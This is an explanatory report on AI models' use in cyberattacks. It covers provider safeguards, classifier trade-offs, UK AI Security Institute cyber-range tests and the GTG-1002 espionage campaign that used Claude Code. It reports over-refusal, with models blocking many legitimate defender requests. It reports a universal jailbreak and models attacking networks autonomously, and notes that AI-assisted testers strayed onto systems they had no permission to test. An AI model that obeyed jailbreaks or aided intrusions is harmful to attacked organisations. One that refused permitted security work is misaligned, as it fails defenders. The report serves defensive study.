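# Preventing and detecting the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks

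## Prevention and detection: the two kinds of control

Cyber misuse of AI models means using systems such as Claude or ChatGPT to break into computers, steal data or disrupt services without the owners' permission. The models behind these systems can read and write software, and many now work as agents that run commands, read the results and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Security teams use these abilities to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but attackers also use them to find flaws to exploit. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry body, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a safety framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

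A company that provides an AI model can address misuse through design controls and monitoring. A design control is a safeguard built into the model or product that works before or while the model answers. Monitoring means examining people's use of the model to find misuse and act on it, and it usually begins after the model has answered some requests. A design control can prevent an attacker from getting any help, but it has to work within moments and with little information, and its mistakes disrupt legitimate work. Monitoring can draw on a longer record of use and interrupts almost nobody, but by the time it detects misuse, the attacker already has some of the answers.

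### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of steps in which an attacker finds a target, gets in, moves through the network and steals data. The *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a public catalogue of attackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE, sorts those methods under 14 goals, from reconnaissance to data theft and damage to systems.

Finding a target is mostly research. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, gives examples such as looking up published software flaws and studying a target's infrastructure and staff. To get in, an attacker either deceives a person or uses a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner never intended. A model can draft the deceptive message, search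 code for the flaw, or write the exploit, which is the program that uses the flaw to gain access. The attacker often gains access to only one unimportant machine, so they then look for passwords and permissions that open others. A model can interpret what it finds and, as an agent, try the next step itself. Once files have been stolen, it can sort through them far faster than a person could.

How much these controls matter depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it. A model that helps an attacker look up a published flaw provides little uplift over a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to focus on bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today, such as discovering an unreported flaw or building complex malware. Most of its members' frameworks base their risk thresholds on whether a model can enable people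 with little expertise to launch sophisticated attacks, or can carry out a whole attack without human help.

### The controls a request meets

Access controls apply before the user types anything. A provider can release a model to a small vetted group and expand access later, or block fraudulent accounts at sign-up. It can also offer verified access, which loosens safeguards for users who have proved who they are and what security work they do. The Frontier Model Forum notes a drawback of these design controls, which is that small organisations may lack the staff and money to pass a demanding check.

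Once the request reaches the model, trained refusal applies. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, then reinforce the answers that human or AI raters prefer, until it will explain how to defend against an attack technique but decline to write ransomware. This is also a design control. It changes the model's behavior but leaves its capabilities largely intact, so it can be undone by further training or by a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop.

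Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the main model, that sort requests and answers into permitted, risky and forbidden categories. Some are language models with written instructions, and others are models that developers have trained on labelled examples. Linear probes, which need the least computing power, read the main model's internal activity while it works, but developers usually have to retrain them for each new version. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation. When one is triggered, the system can add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer, or record the event so that investigators can look for patterns across an account. Classifiers can therefore serve as a design control when they block an answer and as monitoring when they flag activity for later review.

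Classifiers now do nearly all the visible blocking on security work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,290 assignments built on 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For the seven closed models, which are available only through a provider, the providers' filters and fallbacks made up 99.5% of the blocks. This does not show that trained refusal is weak, because a model has no chance to decline when a filter fires first. A control that acts while the model is answering can still act too late. GPT-6 Astra's blocks came at once in 863 of 865 cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 got through an average of almost 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) before its filter stopped it. In twelve assignments, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already left working attack code or demonstrations behind when the block came.

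Fallback is a design control in which the provider sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of leaving it unanswered. Anthropic does this when a cyber filter moves a request from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. If the filter wrongly flags a request, the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

Everything after this point depends on data retention, which means that the provider keeps prompts and answers for a set time so that investigators can find misuse. Many business customers had zero-retention contracts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under these contracts the provider analyses the text and then discards it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for these customers along with the model Claude Fable 5. It already kept ordinary consumers' conversations. CX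 Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company's reason, "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks.

Businesses objected, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, where, as The Stack reports, Anthropic's systems can still check them for misuse. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November and is meant to catch misuse spread over many requests. Its alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This arrangement makes sense for a company worried about a stolen login or a rogue employee, but it would do much less to stop a customer that is itself the attacker.

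A provider that keeps records can review accounts. Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together, which can expose a pattern that no single exchange would show. Its investigators also compare accounts with typical usage and follow hacker forums. These are all forms of monitoring. A ban results from monitoring but then works as a design control, because it stops a known offender from making more requests, at least under the same identity. Shared findings can also feed into design controls. A published report on one group's methods comes from monitoring, and other companies can use it to build their filters, within the limits that privacy law and commercial secrecy put on what companies tell each other.

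### What prevention requires

To stop misuse before the model gives any help, a provider has to recognise harmful requests and know whether the user is authorised to do the work. Its safeguards also have to cover every route to the capability and withstand attempts to bypass them.

Even specialists have difficulty recognizing which requests are risky. Saebo and colleagues split each of their 430 tasks into three jobs: explaining a flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and exploiting it. They treated every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Three security experts scored the demonstrations by how much work would remain before someone could use the result in an attack. Two experts' scores fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky in 18% of comparisons.

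The models did worse than that. Five of the seven closed models blocked every risky request but also blocked between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them by the study's combined measure, answered all but five of the 430 requests for explanation and blocked everything else, almost exactly as if it followed a flat rule of "explain, never demonstrate". Whether that counts as failure depends on what a provider wants to allow, and the result would nearly satisfy one that wants no demonstrations at all. But the two closed models that did answer some requests for demonstrations distinguished poorly between the dangerous ones and the rest, and Opus 4.8 blocked low-risk ones more often (93%) than high-risk ones (76%).

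Another weakness of judging requests one at a time is that an attacker can divide a large job into pieces that each look minor. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing what a request would contribute to an attack against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things, but acknowledges that this is not enough by itself to stop an attacker who splits up the work. Catching that requires looking across many requests, which takes time and stored data, so prevention here relies on monitoring.

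Authorisation is the distinctive problem of security work because much of the field's knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Incident responders have to work out what an intruder's program does after a breach. Either may send a model the same words and the same file as a criminal would. A filter that checks only this material has no basis for distinguishing the professional from the criminal, which *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls the asymmetry problem. Better recognition would not solve it, because even a perfect classifier for exploits could not establish whether the person asking has a contract.

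Asking users whether they are authorised does not settle the matter either, because anyone can claim to be. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examined how models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests that student defenders had made during a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 21.8% of those in which the student mentioned being authorised and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In a smaller trial of five models from 2026, Saebo and colleagues found that a stated purpose made little difference to three. It made the other two worse, as Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra blocked fewer risky ones.

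The alternative is to check identity outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a classifier decide only what category an answer falls into, and that the system release the answer if the user's verified credentials cover that category. The classifier then doesn't have to guess the user's intent, but more depends on whoever checks the credentials. People can forge credentials or change employers, and a legitimate firm may employ a thief, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

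If providers blocked all cybersecurity requests, they would take away real defensive help, mainly from people who obey the rules. Such a block would make sense if the models were reliably better at attack than at repair. However, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared the two on 209 disclosed software flaws and on cryptographic puzzles, and found that which one had the advantage depended on the AI system and the type of weakness.

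Determined attackers also adapt to being blocked by trying variations or opening new accounts, whereas an honest user may give up or complain. A filter's average success on ordinary bad requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it stops a persistent attacker. The worst failure is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole range of requests, so whoever finds it can reuse it for each step of an attack. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of finding one and found wide differences between companies. Some safeguards were hardened, while others could be defeated quickly and cheaply.

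Those differences leave gaps in coverage. Someone refused by one model can try another company's or use someone else's account. Anyone can also download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no provider's filters apply. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested almost never refused, and they succeeded on about six in ten of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Even a provider that controls its own product perfectly can end up only redirecting an attacker to another model, although that has some value if its product is much more capable than the alternatives.

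### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard wrongly treats as misuse. Even an accurate classifier produces many false positives when misuse is rare. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 950 malicious requests before they reach the model and misses 50. It also blocks 19,980 legitimate requests, so only about 4.5% of its 20,930 flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,050 legitimate requests.

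If the provider instead answers every request and uses the same flags only for later review, legitimate users aren't interrupted, but all 1,000 malicious requests get answers, including the 950 that the filter would have stopped. Reviewing the 20,930 flags at five minutes each would still take more than 1,700 hours, roughly a year of work for one analyst. Grouping flags by account would shorten the review considerably, since one attacker may be behind many of them.

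Verification also changes the numbers. Suppose the provider goes back to blocking but exempts verified users, who send 90% of the legitimate requests. The classifier now screens only 99,900 legitimate requests and wrongly blocks 1,998 of them. It still stops 950 malicious requests, so about 32% of its flags are right. This share is higher because about 1 in 100 screened requests is now malicious, instead of 1 in 1,000, and not because the classifier has improved.

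| Arrangement (invented figures) | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged request | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Answer everything, review flags later | 1,000 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Block, with 90% of legitimate requests exempt | 50 | 1,998 | 32% |
| The same, with 100 malicious requests from verified accounts | 145 | 1,998 | 30% |

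The gain holds only if no attacker passes verification. If 100 of the 1,000 malicious requests come from verified accounts, they skip the classifier, which then catches 855 of the other 900. The number of malicious requests answered almost triples, from 50 to 145. The share of flags that are correct falls only from 32% to 30%, so a provider would hardly notice the problem from its flags alone. It would have to examine what its verified users were doing.

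## What models can do in simulated attacks: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

An attacker who gets past a provider's checks can use whatever abilities the model has without them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures these abilities on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for a model to attack. In April 2026, the best model it had tested took over a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By November, a newer model broke into a hardened network on every attempt.

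### How a range test works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began tracking models' cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning them in a chat. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In 2023, models could complete apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. AISI reports that they first completed expert-level tasks, which typically call for more than ten years' experience, in 2025. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence on several machines.

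A range tests the whole attack sequence. In one called The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network and tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a run that stalls halfway still earns a partial score. The institute estimates that the full attack would take a human 20 hours.

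The model works as an agent with standard security tools and no human help until it succeeds or uses up a budget of up to 100 million tokens. When the record of its work grows too long, software condenses it so that the run can continue. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. A failed run therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within its budget.

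A model behaves differently from run to run, so the institute repeats each test, often ten times. Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds three times, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The Last Ones network has no security staff or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The institute also built a vulnerable route through the network for models to find.

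### Results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access to them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models. Neither model could finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to the technology news site The Decoder, both got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems before reaching the control system, so their failure showed little about how they would handle industrial equipment.

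A later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no model had finished that range before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's view that the length of task models can complete alone was doubling "on the order of months, not years".

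| Reported | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
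| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

These networks were so weakly defended that the results did not show how a model would fare against a company that had secured its systems properly. To find out, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on defence, helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and this time the institute did not plant a weak route for attackers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic,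 and security software on individual machines.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI says it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The models had no login credentials or internet access. AISI told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

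GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to figures Zorz gives from the institute's technical report. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some coverage compared with that run were the time taken to build the test, not to pass it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

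The institute was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this on any earlier range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (reproduced in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

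### How hard a target Zero Energy was

Several features made the network easier to attack than the institute intended. A configuration mistake gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. In effect, they began with a foothold inside the network, so the runs don't show whether they could have broken in from outside. The institute also had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026, at least two months before GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in November.

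The range was also small. It had no cloud services and no real users, which Thesis9 notes gave an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The most important limitation for judging the danger to real companies is that automated security software was running but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders and responding to them. The test therefore did not measure whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access for long. But the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve on them.

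The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict the December result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations attacked different systems. Zero Energy's head start and missing protection may also explain some of the difference.

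Irregular's figures also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy while its successor always succeeded. The two models scored close together on short network-attack tasks, at 94% and 100%, but small differences compound over a long attack. If a model had to get 32 steps right in a row without retrying, it would succeed about 14% of the time with a 94% success rate per step, and about 72% of the time with a 99% rate. Real agents do retry, so this is only a rough illustration of how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails on a range into one that usually succeeds.

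The institute says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. A model gets that rating if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy results are evidence of the second ability. The evidence would be stronger if the models had started outside the network, and the next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

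### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

On the day the results came out, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, which warns that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to reassess cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security patches within hours.

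In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had already warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find. The agency advises exposing fewer systems, which makes it harder to break in. The December test can't show how much that would help, because the models on Zero Energy effectively started inside. It does show that an organisation shouldn't count on good configuration alone to contain an intruder who has already got in.

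### Capability, uplift and use

People often treat a result like Zero Energy as a measure of how dangerous a model is to the public. That runs together three quantities:

- Capability is what the model can do under test, here with its safeguards off.
- Uplift is what the model adds for a particular person.
- Use is what attackers actually do with it.

The same model can give different attackers different amounts of uplift. A skilled state team that could already break into a network like Zero Energy would work faster with GPT-6.2 Astra but perhaps gain no new access, while a beginner might get almost the entire attack from the model. Even large uplift to thousands of people may not lead to attacks, if they never try to misuse the model or the provider's safeguards stop them.

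The ranges measure capability, and the institute says its Zero Energy results do not reflect public use, where safeguards apply. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a similar warning about its own tests.

Results with the safeguards off matter to a provider because they show what the model could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The results also give some warning of what people will later be able to run without going through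 a provider, since the institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have a model with people who don't, and the institute did not do this on Zero Energy. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with 40 participants. The researchers paired people mainly by penetration-testing experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. Experts checked each reported weakness against the evidence and scored its severity from one to eight points.

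Participants with the agent scored 65.95 points on average, and those without it scored 26.75. The assisted participant did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The two groups differed most in how far they got into the network. All 40 participants broke into the internet-facing part, but 13 of the 20 assisted participants found weaknesses on the internal network behind it, compared with three of the 20 working alone. Skill still mattered a lot, and the highest score, 158, went to someone without the agent.

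Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network by itself. It scored 76, more than the average assisted human, but never got into the internal network, although most of the people using it did. The participants stepped in 1,131 times in all, most often to tell the agent what to do next. Testing a model alone can therefore understate how much it helps a person who can steer it, although a single run is weak evidence of what the agent could not do.

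The study gives an average for one group using one model, so it doesn't show how much a complete beginner would gain, which is what many companies' risk thresholds are about. The assisted participants were also more likely to stray onto systems they had no permission to test, which matters to professionals but hardly at all to criminals. Fifteen of the 20 did so, against two of the 20 without the agent.

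*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants who used AI in a live university contest. It also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, so the participants can be compared with the agents. But the study had no matched group working without AI, so it can't show how much the tools improved anyone's performance.

Evidence about attackers' use of AI has to come from real attacks, including the criminal and state activity that providers find in their own records. So far, this evidence shows slower change than the range results. In September, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This gives some reassurance, but little about the future,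 because the Astra results are newer and attackers may take time to change their methods. Victims and investigators may also be unable to tell whether an intruder used AI.

### Whether established security practice can manage the threat

Many security specialists think the alarm is overdone. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* in September, after AI agents from multiple companies had reached real systems on the open internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objected to the reasoning that AI will be able to hack everything and therefore control everything. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC,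 dismissed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive about agents taking over the internet because it did not explain how they would persist or escape law enforcement.

Much of this argument concerns AI systems escaping human control, and it applies only partly to misuse. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, said that the most capable models could not copy themselves into the wild because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". That may be a good answer to fears of a runaway model, but it doesn't address misuse by criminals, who only need an account with the provider.

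Zero Energy partly tests the more general claim that ordinary security practice can largely handle AI-driven attacks. The network followed many standard practices, and experts had reviewed its design, but the two Astra models still defeated it in all 23 completed runs. The preventive part of standard practice was not enough against an intruder of this ability who already had a foothold, at least with one protection switched off and updates slightly out of date.

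The other half is detecting and removing intruders, and here the sceptics' argument still holds because the range had no defenders. Two results suggest that defenders would help. Although GPT-6 Astra mastered Zero Energy, it was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding, succeeding 52% of the time on Irregular's short evasion tests, compared with Sol's 51%. The median run also took 15 hours, which would give a security team a fair chance to notice something.

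However, detection has to be very good when attempts are this cheap. Suppose defenders caught nine in ten attacks and each attempt cost the attacker $168. One success would then cost $1,680 on average, which is little to pay for control of a company's research network. Many organisations also have no one on watch overnight, so a five-hour run could finish before anyone came to work. Martin reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defences may struggle to keep up.

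The NCSC and its sceptical former head differ more in tone than in remedies, since patching faster and exposing fewer systems are also established practice. The December result means that organisations have to do these things more quickly and thoroughly. AI providers can also help detect such attacks in a way that the target company cannot, because an attack that runs for 15 hours and uses 73 million tokens leaves a long record on the provider's computers while it is under way. A provider that examines this record in time could cut the attacker off before the attack is complete.

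## The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign through its own monitoring and cut off the attackers' access, but by then they had broken into several organisations. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and believes "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, to target roughly 30 organisations. These included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

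Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims, but said they included major technology companies and government agencies. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a review of a year of misuse, added critical infrastructure to that list and gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score. A provider sees only what passes through its own systems, so there may have been other intrusions that Anthropic could not confirm.

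### Who did what

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same title, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

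The full report gives times for two examples. In one, the model worked for one to four hours towards breaking into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest model runs and the longest with the longest, people accounted for 3% to 5% of the total time. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort, so the model's share depends a good deal on what one counts.

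None of these figures seems to include building the software framework that gave Claude its tasks and tracked the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. The uplift was mostly in labour, since the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools and Anthropic found no attack techniques that specialists did not already know. A state-sponsored group could presumably have hired ten people, but with Claude one operator could do their work and pursue several targets at once.

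### When Anthropic noticed

The most detailed timeline comes from Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities. He testified under oath at a congressional hearing in December 2025, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) reproduces his statement. Graham gave no date for the first attack, but he said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, which places that activity in the first half of September.

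| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First half of September 2025 (inferred) | The group begins the first attacks that Anthropic could confirm |
| Mid-September | An automated system raises an alert and people start to investigate |
| The following ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, warns affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| November 13 | Anthropic publishes its account |
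| December 17 | Graham testifies to Congress |

Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the attack was sustained. Claude was valuable to the group because they could use it heavily, but that heavy use also helped expose them. A smaller or slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The group may also have kept some access to Claude during the ten-day investigation, because Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. If the last ban came on the last day, the group had some access for up to 24 days after its first confirmed attack. An organisation attacked at the start could have waited just as long for a warning.

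Monitoring ended the group's known access to Claude and alerted organisations that might not have realised they were under attack. It also gave Anthropic technical evidence to share with other AI companies, which could then look for the same group among their own users. The harm this prevented is harder to estimate because Anthropic has not said how many of the intrusions came before the alert, or how many attempts it interrupted.

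A ban could not undo all of the damage. The group had already copied private data, and Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks. Those teams would not have needed Claude to keep using that access. For these victims, Anthropic's warning was the useful part of its response because it gave them a reason to search their own networks.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that the group was well resourced and had worked hard to hide, and that the pieces of its activity looked harmless until viewed together. Magaziner suggested that a request to look for vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule might have exposed GTG-1002 sooner, but with many false positives from penetration testers and developers checking their own code.

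The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considered detection within two weeks fast given how hard such a campaign is to detect, but pointed out that the attackers could keep operating throughout. Two weeks is a long time compared with how quickly the model worked in the examples in Anthropic's report. A model that needs a few hours to break into a network and a few more to sort through its data can do both many times in that period.

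### The safeguards already in place

Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to refuse harmful requests. It also ran classifiers for cyber misuse, but Graham listed these among its systems for detecting suspicious activity, so they served to monitor misuse rather than block it. These safeguards did not stop the campaign, which the group had put considerable resources into disguising.

Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers and began work on systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues report, it was also blocking some prohibited activity on its most capable models as requests came in, including ransomware development and mass data theft. This design control might have interfered with the last stage of GTG-1002's work, but it would probably have done less against the earlier stages, which resembled ordinary security testing. The company is also developing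 ways to recognise long chains of autonomous actions, which are closer to what exposed the group.

### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers quickly criticised the report, many of them because they could check so little of it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search for the same intruder. He also said that the techniques were all familiar and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

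Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Those organisations could then search for the indicators, but everyone else still could not, and the private sharing did not help independent researchers verify the account. SC Media noted that disclosures of state espionage usually come with government involvement, statements from victims and outside analysis, and that the security community would be watching for these. Graham's testimony and the 2026 review added useful detail, but both came from Anthropic.

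Outsiders also have to take the link to China partly on trust. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that no independent agency had confirmed the link, and that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Klein and Graham have given some of their reasons for it. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones that Chinese intelligence would want. Its operators also kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and time off for holidays. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and a careful group could fake them. The technical evidence is probably much stronger, but Klein said he could not disclose everything.

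Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Their efforts to hide make this less likely. Graham said they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

### How autonomous the campaign was

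Anthropic's post called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention", but Klein said in his interview that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because a human operator was still necessary. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation as "partially autonomous", which fits the published details better.

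Some academics doubted even the 80% to 90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen said that the campaign looked like a hybrid, with people supervising the critical decisions, and that existing scripts and frameworks could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the story plausible but probably overstated.

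Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have handled. Klein's estimate that Claude replaced a team of ten does not settle this, because ordinary automation might have replaced some of those people too.

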